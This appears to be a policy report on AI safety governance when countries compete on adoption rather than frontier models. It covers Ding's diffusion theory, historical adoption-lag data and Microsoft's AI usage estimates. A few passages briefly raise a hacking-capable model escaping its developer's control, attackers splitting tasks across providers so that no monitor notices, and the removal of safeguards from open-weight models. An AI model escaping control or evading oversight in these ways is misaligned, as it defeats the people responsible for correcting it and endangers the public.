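# AI safety governance when countries compete on adoption rather than frontier models

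## Two accounts of how AI gives a country an advantage

AI safety governance is the body of laws, technical controls and international agreements through which governments try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments also compete over AI, especially the United States and China, and officials often cite that competition as a reason to regulate lightly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from Washington. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for less red tape. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with "European style regulations".

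This reasoning assumes that a country gains by having the best model first. Some scholars of technology and international politics think the gain comes mostly from how widely and well a country uses a technology, whoever invented it. If they are right, safety rules may cost a country less than the racing argument implies, and the most useful rules may belong in different places.

### Inventing a technology and using it

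Economists count the steam engine and electricity as general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads to most of the economy, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The third feature delays the economic gains. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe give the example of factories, where the main productivity gains from electrification came only after plants had rebuilt their whole power distribution system so that each machine ran on its own electric motor. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that such a technology usually takes several decades after it is first invented to affect the productivity of a whole economy.

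In September 2023, Ding explained the difference between innovation capacity and diffusion capacity to the US Senate's intelligence committee. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) defines innovation capacity as a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread and adopt innovations across its economy after they first appear. Ding accepted that the two often go together, because a pioneer has a head start in adoption and much practical know-how is hard to pass on to people who were not there when it developed. But a country can be strong in one and weak in the other, because adoption also depends on schooling, openness to trade and the institutions that carry technology from laboratories to firms. Latecomers sometimes spread a technology faster than its inventors did. Ding cited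 an estimate that 93 percent of total factor productivity growth in rich countries (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) came from knowledge that originated abroad.

Ding argued that China had what he calls a diffusion deficit, meaning strong innovation capacity but weak diffusion capacity. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation indicators, such as research spending by the top three firms, close to the United States' 11.9. On diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. These indicators are rough proxies and predate the current generation of AI, but they show that the choice of indicator can change which country appears to be ahead.

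### Monopoly in a new industry, or use across the economy

In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book. The fear rested on what scholars call leading-sector theory, which holds that a few new, fast-growing industries drive each era's growth. These were textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution, and electricity and chemicals in the second. The country that dominates invention in those industries earns monopoly profits and captures export markets while its rivals are still catching up. Its gains come early and mostly from within the new industry, and they shrink as its monopoly does. A government that believes this will support its leading companies, protect their secrets and treat even a one-month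 lead as important.

Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), offers a rival account, the theory of general-purpose technology diffusion. In this account, the gains come late and arise in many industries at once, and the country that adopts the technology most intensively gets the largest share, wherever it was invented. Elite laboratories matter less than a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a warehouse or a clinic. Ding therefore recommends community colleges, skills certificates and advisory services for small businesses. The argument has drawn interest well outside universities, including from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Other scholars dispute his reading of the historical cases, especially Japan's.

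A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement between the two camps. Suppose one country invents a technology and spreads it through its economy at a steady rate over 40 years. A rival obtains it two years later but spreads it in 25 years, and its use passes the inventor's during the sixth year. If a year of complete adoption counts as one, the inventor's use over the 40 years totals 20 and the rival's totals 25.5. Starting a year later would have lowered the inventor's total to about 19, while spreading the technology in 35 years would have raised it to 22.5.

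On these figures, a year's delay at the start matters less than a modest improvement in uptake. But the example assumes much of what Ding's argument requires: that the rival can get the technology, that a year of use is worth the same to both countries, and that the inventor earns nothing extra for being first. A leading-sector theorist would reject the last assumption, as would anyone who expects a lead in AI to widen because AI speeds up AI research.

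### The limits Ding sets

Ding does not offer the theory as a complete account of national power. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book addresses a narrow question about how new technology helped a country such as Britain lead in productivity and economic efficiency. In his Senate testimony, he said the theory concerns long-run economic growth and has less bearing on military power, control over global supply chains, and prestige. An assessment centred on innovation may be right in those areas.

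It is debatable how much the exception for military power weakens Ding's account. Ding noted that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches, and in *Engines of Power* he and Dafoe extend the theory of general-purpose technologies to armed forces. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues the opposite. It claims that military capabilities from AI "will not diffuse slowly", and that a government controlling a new model could deploy a new capability in targeting or finding software flaws within weeks. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a stake in the answer. Still, both claims could hold for different uses, since an army would probably take much longer to rebuild its logistics around AI than a small unit of hackers would take to start using a new model.

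Anthropic's paper is also a useful statement of the general frontier-focused position because it gives adoption a role. It names four fronts of competition (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and ranks intelligence first, partly because better models drive adoption. But it concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by integrating them faster and more effectively. It differs from Ding on how much intelligence matters relative to adoption.

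### Would regulation let China race ahead?

Based on his analysis, Ding told the senators that claims that American safety regulation would let China race ahead in AI "do not hold water". Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding made the fuller case that year in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023). They judged that Chinese language models trailed their international competitors by years rather than months. They also argued that Chinese developers relied on American research, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers would too.

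The gap has since shrunk to a fraction of that. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Regulators can therefore no longer rely on a lead of years.

The slipstream argument has held up better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. As Arbel and Tokson recount, the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Chinese laboratories also train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. But Chan credits those laboratories with innovations of their own,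 so slower progress at the American frontier would probably slow them only partly.

The gap and the slipstream both concern who can build the best model and have little to do with diffusion. The theory of diffusion gives a separate reason to doubt that regulation is ruinous, and this reason holds even if China is not far behind. If decades of adoption decide the economic outcome, a few months at the frontier make only a small difference.

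### Advantage and danger

This section has so far covered where national advantage comes from, which is a separate question from where danger comes from. People who talk about an AI race tend to merge the two, as if the model that makes a country strong must also be the one that threatens everybody.

Sometimes a country's advantage and the danger both come from adopting AI. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China's plan to embed AI throughout society could bring great growth and also speed up social unrest. In other cases, the danger has little connection with any country's advantage. Chan warned the House committee about criminals and other non-state groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and no government gains from that.

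Evidence that economies absorb AI slowly is weak evidence that danger will arrive slowly. A country's productivity depends on something like its average user, so millions of workers and firms have to change what they do before the figures move. The damage from a deliberate attack depends on the most dangerous user, and one may be enough. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants before they could profit from electricity, but a group that wants to break into a hospital's computers has no comparable rebuilding to do.

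### What follows if advantage comes from adoption

If Ding is right about growth, slowing the frontier sets a country back less than the racing argument implies, provided that people can still use existing models and the country can catch up later. Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a lead is worth little, though they acknowledge that makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept their leads for decades. Slowing the frontier could still set a country back somewhat, and the military exception remains.

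Competing on adoption moves the pressure to cut corners to deployment. Officials who think the country with the first model wins are tempted to skip tests before release, while those who think the country with the widest use wins are tempted to hurry AI into courts, clinics and weapons before anyone knows how it behaves there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, ordered the integration of AI into a variety of American military systems and declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. His order shows that a government focused on adoption can be as hasty as one racing to build frontier models.

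The number of actors to govern also grows, so a regulator cannot reach them all by inspecting the few companies that build frontier models. Deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, include banks, schools and town councils. Open-weight models add more actors, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chan adds that a sophisticated attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough to become suspicious.

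Finally, frontier models may pose some dangers before anyone adopts them. The premise neither implies this nor rules it out, but this possibility limits how far the other inferences can go. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a model like that escapes its developer's control, or someone steals a copy, it could cause harm before it is widely adopted.

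### Three fields of policy and seven cases

Governments can act on these inferences in three policy areas. Safety regulation places duties on developers, deployers or both. Compute controls restrict access to computing power, mainly by limiting exports of advanced chips. They affect both the training compute developers use to create a model and the inference compute needed to run it for users. International coordination covers agreements, shared standards and channels for warnings between states. A frontier-focused strategy aims all three at the few developers of the most capable models and the computing power they train on. A diffusion-centred strategy, which treats wide and effective use as the main source of national advantage, would focus first on deployers and the conditions under which they can adopt AI safely.

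Current policies can help test each inference. China's AI Plus programme is the closest to a national strategy centred on diffusion. Chan describes Beijing's goal as spreading AI through industry and public services rather than reaching human-level AI first. If pressure moves to deployment, it should be visible in China, in Europe, where lawmakers have postponed duties for high-risk AI, and in Utah, which has let an AI system prescribe medicines. American chip controls are relevant to the drawbacks of slowing a rival, because the same chips are used for training and everyday use. The problem of many actors is hardest with Chinese open-weight models, because the developer is in a different jurisdiction from the firms that build on its work. These models are popular in American companies and in African markets, where Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races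 in Africa*, sees Washington "missing a second race: diffusion". Diplomacy, from the sharing of nuclear safety technology to the recent US–China talks and the New Delhi summit, provides evidence on whether rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete.

The two remaining cases are the most likely to cause problems for a diffusion-centred strategy. Models that can hack may be dangerous even if only a few people use them. AI that speeds up AI research could turn a short lead at the frontier into a lasting one, which would undermine Ding's account of advantage and any reassurance about danger drawn from it.

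## How long countries take to adopt technologies, from steamships to chatbots

The inventor and the rival in the earlier example differed in when they began to use a technology and how fast its use then spread. Economists have estimated both for most countries. Their results suggest that the starting date mattered a good deal in the nineteenth century and that the amount of use mattered more in the twentieth. But these economists were trying to explain why some countries are poor, and a finding about Nigeria and the United States may not apply to the United States and China.

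### Dating an arrival that nobody recorded

Older research on diffusion measured the share of potential users, such as farms or firms, that had adopted a technology. That requires detailed records, which few countries have. National totals, such as steamship tonnage or the number of telegrams sent, are easier to find, and the Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset collects them. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008; revised 2010) used CHAT to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

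A country's total use of a technology depends on how long the country has had it, how heavily people use it, and how big the economy is. Comin and Hobijn separate these factors by assuming that the adoption curve for a given technology has the same shape in every country. Use grows quickly just after the technology arrives, when each improved version adds a lot to the few already in use, and more slowly later. The curve is shifted right by the length of the delay in a country that starts late, and is lower in a country that uses the technology less. So if growth in use is still slowing sharply in one country but has settled into a steady trend in another, the first country probably started more recently.

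The equation they estimate is:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

- m is the logarithm of the technology measure, such as ship tonnage, in year t.
- y is the logarithm of the country's GDP, and y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person.
- T is the year of adoption, which equals the year of invention plus the adoption lag.
- β₁ sets the height of the curve and differs between countries. It absorbs units of measurement, general productivity and the price of equipment.
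- β₂ is a steady trend over time, and β₃ scales the bracketed term. Both are the same for all countries.
- μ and α are fixed in advance at 1.3 and 0.3, the first from estimates of price mark-ups in manufacturing and the second from capital's share of American output.
- ε is the error.

The adoption year T affects the shape of the curve only through ln(t − T). That term adds 0.3β₃/(t − T) to the growth rate of m, an amount that falls from 0.03β₃ ten years after adoption to 0.006β₃ after fifty years. Comin and Hobijn infer the lag from this slowdown, so a country can use little of a technology and still have a short lag.

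They first estimate the equation for the United States, where they trust the data most. They then keep the American values of β₂ and β₃ and estimate β₁ and T separately for each other country. This works less well for telegraphs and passenger railways. Their use fell in the United States late in the period, so the American trend does not fit countries where use had not fallen.

Measured from an American patent of 1788, the estimated adoption lags for steam and motor ships are 25 years for the United States (1813), 80 for Argentina (1868), 113 for Japan (1901) and 171 for Nigeria (1959). Each estimate summarises the shape of a country's whole data series, not the arrival of its first steamship. Japan's is particularly unreliable because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet, a loss that no smooth curve can fit.

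Only 836 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data gave plausible and precise results. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of cases because the estimated adoption year was more than ten years before the technology's invention. They suspect the gaps are worst for old technologies in poor countries, which would make poor countries' lags look shorter than they were.

### Lags have shortened, but they used to be very long

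The average lag is 47 years in the 2008 version and about 45 in the published version. The lags vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Singapore and Hong Kong each adopted personal computers after 14 years and the internet after seven.

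For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average time it took to reach a country fell by 4.3 years. The trend was much the same before and after 1950, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation started it. If it had continued to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the expected lag would be below zero. The trend therefore has to flatten at some point, but a very short lag for chatbots is roughly what one would expect from two centuries of data.

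Adoption delays have shrunk in poor regions too. Sub-Saharan African countries adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country, the telephone ten years later, and the most recent technologies in the sample only one or two years later. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan changed more. They often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted post-1950 technologies about as fast as rich countries. Latin America went from adopting technologies faster than average to adopting them more slowly.

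Comin and Hobijn connect lags with incomes using a growth model in which each extra year of lag lowers income by a fixed fraction, equal to the growth rate of productivity divided by 1 − α. With American values of 1.4 percent for productivity growth and 0.3 for α, the fraction is 2 percent. In the model, a country that adopted every technology 30 years later than the United States would be about 45 percent poorer. When they compared the model's predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries, differences in lags accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

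The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much income a country loses when regulation delays adoption. If safety testing permanently made a country adopt every new technology three months later, its income would be about 0.5 percent lower than otherwise. Delaying AI alone would cost less, as long as AI is only one source of growth among many. But if AI raised productivity growth to 10 percent a year, a three-month delay would cost about 3.5 percent of income. So a short delay costs little only if AI affects growth the way an ordinary general-purpose technology does. People who expect AI to speed up growth several times over have a consistent reason to worry about delays of a few months.

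### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to the height of the curve. The study, published in 2018, covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. After allowing for the effect of income on demand, they treat what remains of the difference in height as a difference in intensity of use. The average lag in their sample is 42 years, and the average intensity in non-Western countries is 47 percent of the Western level. ("Western" here includes Japan.)

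They found that over the last 200 years, adoption lags shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival dates converged. But intensity of use diverged, with a wider gap between rich and poor countries for recent technologies than for those invented two centuries ago.

Over roughly the same period, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in the rest of the world rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, an increase by a factor of 3.9 by the paper's calculation. With the estimated lags and intensities, the paper's growth model produces an increase by a factor of 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase. Differences in lags account for a significant part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, while growing differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

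This is probably the best long-run evidence for a diffusion-centred strategy. A twentieth-century government that secured early access to a technology but left it in a few showcase factories would have missed most of the gain. The study is less helpful on what such a government should have done instead. Comin and Mestieri mention possible obstacles, including taxes, interest groups that block a technology, and missing complements such as roads for trucks, but explicitly decline to say which ones caused the divergence.

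### The usage lag

An older measure is easier to grasp because it needs no estimated curve. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) takes a country's use of a technology per person in a given year and measures how many years earlier the United States was last at that level. Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. When a country's level falls between two American observations, the paper interpolates between them.

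The measure answers an objection by the economist David Weil, who argued that India could not be a century behind in technology because Indian producers already used computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that it also matters how many they used. In 1990, 70 of 112 countries had cars, but no more per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Ford sold its first Model T.

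The table gives average usage lags for six technologies. The last column gives the longest possible lag, since no country can lag by more years than the technology has existed.

| Technology | Year of invention | Year measured | Average usage lag | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1876 | 1970 | 63 years | 94 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1990 | 58 years | 108 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 1990 | 66 years | 105 years |
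| Personal computers | 1973 | 2002 | 18 years | 29 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 2002 | 8 years | 29 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 2002 | 9 years | 19 years |

The average country's lag in usage equaled 62 percent of the technology's age for personal computers and 63 percent for cars, although computers seem at first to have spread much more evenly. The lag was slightly smaller for the internet by this measure, and only mobile phones were clearly different. Comin and colleagues warned in 2006 that it was too early to say whether usage lags had really shortened, and the warning applies even more to chatbots, which are only a few years old.

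They also found that countries that lag in one technology tend to lag in others. The average correlation between usage lags across the technologies in their sample was 0.79. A country's lag in electricity in 1950 predicted its lag in internet use in 2002, with a correlation of 0.81. This suggests that diffusion capacity is a lasting and fairly general trait of a country, although the East Asian cases show that it can change within a few decades.

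Mobile phones are an exception. Engineers at the American company Motorola made the first call from a portable cellular phone in 1973, but by 2002 the United States had fewer mobile phones per person than 32 of 145 countries. These included the Czech Republic and Slovenia, which were both much poorer than the United States. So the country that invents a technology can lose the lead in using it, as Ding's theory allows, and leading in the use of one technology need not bring a lead in income.

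### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has the widest current comparison of AI use across countries. It estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, 17.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 percent. The United States, where many of the leading models come from, was 21st with 31.3 percent.

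Microsoft's second-quarter figures, released in September, put AI adoption among working-age people at 18.8 percent worldwide and 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States rose to 33.0 percent and stayed in 21st place (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in three months.

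These numbers give a rough estimate of the usage lag for AI. Japan reached 24.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The United States had passed that level in the first half of 2025, at 26.3 percent, so Japan was about a year or slightly more behind. The lag for South Korea and Singapore is zero, because the United States has never used AI as widely as they do now.

The adoption gap between the "Global North", Microsoft's term for rich industrial countries, and the "Global South" keeps widening in percentage points. Microsoft emphasises this widening, but the ratio between the two adoption rates has hardly changed.

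| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Comin and Mestieri's divergence concerns relative differences, so the ratio is the better comparison. So far, it gives little sign that AI is repeating the twentieth-century pattern. Part of the remaining gap comes from older technologies. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.1 percent of people in the North had internet access, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, a much smaller difference.

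AI use has grown most strikingly in Asia, and Microsoft attributes much of this growth to better models. The share of people using AI in Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Models' accuracy on Japanese professional examinations had climbed from about 50 percent in early generations to over 90 percent in recent ones. In South Korea, use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. The timing does not prove that better models caused the growth, since Japan also introduced national AI policies in this period. But it suggests that frontier progress and diffusion are harder to separate than the debate between Ding and his critics can make them sound, even when a foreign company builds the better model.

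### How Microsoft makes the estimate

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these figures. All five researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI products, but they are fairly open about the method's weaknesses. Their basic formula multiplies the share of Microsoft users who use AI by the share of the population with a desktop computer or tablet, and by a factor that adds use on phones.

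The researchers start with usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft and count visits to a list of AI sites and apps. They leave out people who used the Microsoft product for less than 90 minutes in the month. Many users, especially in parts of Europe, refuse to share these records. If a country's sharing rate is below the world average, the researchers blend its figure for AI use with the world average for AI use. For example, if 30 percent of observed users in a country use AI, the world average is 15 percent, and the country's sharing rate is half the world's, they record 22.5 percent. This keeps small samples from producing extreme figures, but it also pulls unusual countries towards the world average.

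Misra and colleagues next adjust for access to devices. They rescale the number of computers and tablets per working-age person so that the country with the fewest gets a factor of 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The floor prevents estimates near zero in very poor countries and may therefore overstate use there. To add phones, they assume that the ratio of mobile to desktop use is the same for AI as for the web in general. They also assume that using AI on one device does not make a person more likely to use it on the other. If 20 percent of people use AI on a desktop and 15 percent on a phone, the assumed overlap is 3 percent and the total is 32 percent. If all the phone users also used AI on a desktop, the true total would be 20 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume.

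Adoption in China is hard to compare with adoption in the United States because Microsoft has limited records in China, as it does in Russia and Iran. The list of 19 sites and apps includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Misra and colleagues estimate that Chinese use rose from 8 to 20 percent of working-age people after DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, while American use stayed at around 25 percent. Their country table, which averages over a longer period, has China at 15.4 percent. Because of the gaps in the data, the true figure could easily be higher, and these estimates are not a sound basis for concluding that the United States is ahead of China in adoption.

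Other measures have different limitations. Anthropic publishes an index that compares each country's share of the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, with the country's share of the world's working-age people. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index cannot settle the comparison either. The World Bank has ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis rank highest, probably because a few heavy users can raise the average considerably in a small population.

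Surveys of businesses give much higher adoption figures than data on individuals. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78 percent of companies said they used AI in at least one business function, while their own data show that about 15 percent of the world's working-age people used AI. Both figures can be right, since a company counts as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot.

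### Use and productivity

Microsoft's estimate and the business surveys count users without measuring how much each one does with AI, so they capture only part of what Comin and Mestieri mean by intensity of use. A student who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much in Microsoft's figure as an engineer who works with one all day. A hospital or factory that runs a model inside its own software may not show up at all, because its staff never visit a chatbot's website. Yet Ding expects most of the economic gain to come from changes of that sort, which resemble the rebuilding of factories around electric motors.

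Microsoft has some evidence of how intensively programmers use AI from GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns. Uploads of code to GitHub were 78 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The number of code changes that AI agents helped make and developers accepted rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. This is heavy use in one industry, but the figures measure activity, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful software.

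National wealth predicts AI use fairly well. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by AI use and by GDP per person. They think lack of internet access holds poor countries back more than lack of interest, because in the 15 countries with the lowest internet coverage, 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. This difference is weak evidence of greater interest, because the floor in the device adjustment raises estimates in exactly these countries, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any error.

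### Do the old data apply to great powers?

Even if all the historical findings are correct, they may have little to do with competition between the United States and China. The studies based on CHAT were mostly designed to explain differences in income between rich and poor countries. Comin and Mestieri divide the world into Western countries and the rest, which puts the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan in the same group. The factors that kept telephones scarce in Nigeria may not determine which of two industrial powers grows faster.

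One result in Comin and Hobijn's paper weakens this objection. Among high-income industrial countries, differences in adoption lags matched differences in income almost one for one, compared with about a quarter in the full sample. Adoption therefore seems at least as relevant among rich countries as between rich and poor ones. But the result is a footnote to a comparison of incomes, and the direction of causation is uncertain because rich countries can also afford to adopt technologies sooner.

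Comin and Hobijn note that most of the major technologies of the last two centuries came from the United States or Britain, and that both countries also adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world. Their high incomes are therefore consistent with both Ding's theory and the leading-sector theory he rejects. Japan and the four East Asian economies are better evidence for Ding, since they closed much of the income gap while adopting technologies that others had invented. But catching up is different from overtaking a leader, so the evidence that adoption helps countries overtake has to come from Ding's own comparisons of great powers, including Japan and the Soviet Union.

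Governments also compete for more than income per person. China was already a major power in 2000, although Comin and colleagues estimate that its income per person was then at the level the United States had passed in 1894. A country with a very large population can have low average use of a technology and still have enough skilled users to build a formidable army or AI industry.

The historical record makes it likely that wide use of a technology matters more for long-run prosperity than a short head start. The historical evidence for the same claim about power is much weaker.

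### Arrival before oversight

Long adoption lags could make a technology safer for late adopters. A country that received steamships 80 years after their invention could, in principle, copy the boiler inspections and insurance rules that earlier users had developed after accidents. Late adopters of AI have little time to learn this way. Misra and colleagues estimated that 6 percent of working-age people in Rwanda and 8 percent in Kenya were using AI by the middle of 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Those figures may be too high, for the reasons given above, but people in both countries are clearly already using AI.

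The ability to oversee AI probably spreads more slowly than AI itself. A regulator needs engineers who can test a system, hospitals and banks that report failures, and courts that understand the reports. None of the studies here measures this ability, but it seems likely to depend more on how intensively a country uses a technology than on when the technology arrived, because it requires many people who have worked with the technology for some time. If so, most countries will have AI systems for years before they can supervise them well.

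Many of the people affected live in those countries. Microsoft's second-quarter averages for the North, the South and the world imply that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South. Roughly two thirds of the world's AI users therefore live there, despite the lower rate of use. To be that large, the South must include China and India, which both have more capacity to regulate than Rwanda, but it also includes most of Africa and Latin America.

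Unequal regulatory capacity is a reason to keep some duties on developers rather than put them all on deployers, even if one thinks that national advantage comes almost entirely from use. Duties on hospitals and banks make sense in a country with capable regulators, because those organisations know how they use a system. Where regulators are few, the same duties may exist only on paper, and people depend more on safeguards that the developer built in before release. This protection is weaker for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which have users in Africa, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

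Low intensity limits some dangers. If few hospitals in a country rely on AI, a faulty model can harm few patients. But low intensity protects less against deliberate misuse, which may take only one person.

If use jumps when a model becomes good at a language, as the evidence from Japan and South Korea suggests, developers can anticipate where their next users will be. They could then check whether a model's safeguards hold in a language before improvements in that language bring in millions of new users. The multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but it tests knowledge, not safety. Governments with testing institutes could also share their results with those that have none.

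## Japan, the Soviet Union and the study of national innovation systems

Adoption data show how far one country lags behind another, but not why. Comin and Mestieri left open which obstacles kept use low in poorer countries. In the 1980s, another group of economists studied a similar question by comparing the institutions of individual countries, above all Japan and the Soviet Union. Both countries set out to catch up with the West and spent heavily on research, but Soviet factories were far slower to adopt the results. The reason matters for safety too, because the organisations that teach people to use a technology might also teach them to use it safely.

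### The origins of the idea

In the 1960s and 1970s, Japan and West Germany gained export markets even as their prices and labour costs rose relative to their competitors'. Britain lost ground even though its goods became relatively cheaper. Freeman (1982) used such evidence in *Technological Infrastructure and International Competitiveness* to argue that price mattered less in manufacturing trade than economists had assumed. Only 4 percent of British companies that imported textile machinery in the 1970s said they did so because it was cheaper. More than 80 percent gave reasons such as better performance or the lack of a suitable British machine.

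Christopher Freeman, an economist at the University of Sussex, wrote the paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Earlier studies had linked export success in particular industries to research and patents. Freeman wanted to know why some countries pulled ahead in many industries at once, and why so few of their followers caught up. He thought this was partly because the leaders have moved on by the time a follower has imported and mastered today's technology. For the rest of the explanation, he looked at what a country's industries share, such as its schools, its financial markets and the links between companies and laboratories.

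The Danish economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall, who published the paper two decades later, believed it was the first written work to use the phrase "national system of innovation". Freeman said he learned the phrase from colleagues in Aalborg. Lundvall traced the idea itself to Friedrich List, a German economist who wrote in the 1840s, but Godin (2010), in *National Innovation System*, found no line of research connecting List to Freeman. Godin traced it to a 1974 book in which Freeman called the nuclear, military and space research of the previous two decades a "military innovation system" and hoped that one devoted to social welfare would replace it. The new system would need a mechanism for "stimulating, monitoring and regulating innovation", which Freeman thought no country yet had. So the idea included regulation from early on, although Godin thinks later authors forgot these origins.

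### Institutions that help a country absorb technology

Freeman's book on Japan, *Technology Policy and Economic Performance* (1987), described a national innovation system as the network of public and private institutions that create, import, modify and spread technologies. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry helped companies choose and license foreign technology. Company engineers took imported products apart and redesigned the production process along with the product. Schools and workplace training supplied people who could run and repair new equipment, and know-how passed between manufacturers and suppliers in the same industrial group.

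Two edited volumes then broadened the work beyond Japan. In *National Systems of Innovation* (1992), Lundvall emphasised how the makers and users of a technology learn from each other. A company that builds machines, for example, improves them by hearing what goes wrong on its customers' factory floors. Richard Nelson's *National Innovation Systems* (1993) compared 15 countries and attributed success mainly to capable firms under strong competitive pressure and to education systems that trained the people those firms needed.

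In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why a company needs researchers even if it only wants to use other people's inventions. Absorptive capacity is a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. It depends largely on what the company already knows. A company's own research therefore helps it understand what others have discovered, as well as develop new products.

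Between 1950 and 1957, the Soviet Union supported 156 projects to build advanced industrial plants in China. Because of haphazard delays and the sudden end of the alliance, some plants received Soviet machines and know-how while others received only the machines. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* compares the two groups and finds that receiving both had large and lasting effects on a plant's performance, while the benefit of machines alone was short-lived. The comparison is an unusually good test of how much know-how matters because the delays make it less likely that planners gave the most help to the most promising plants.

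### Continuous casting in two countries

Steelmakers used to pour molten steel into moulds, let it harden into ingots, and reheat the ingots to roll them into slabs. In continuous casting, the molten steel flows through a cooled mould and emerges as one long strand, which saves metal and energy. By the usual account, the Soviet Union introduced the process about five years before Japan did. But in 1980 the Soviet Union made only 10.7 percent of its steel this way, while Japan made 59 percent.

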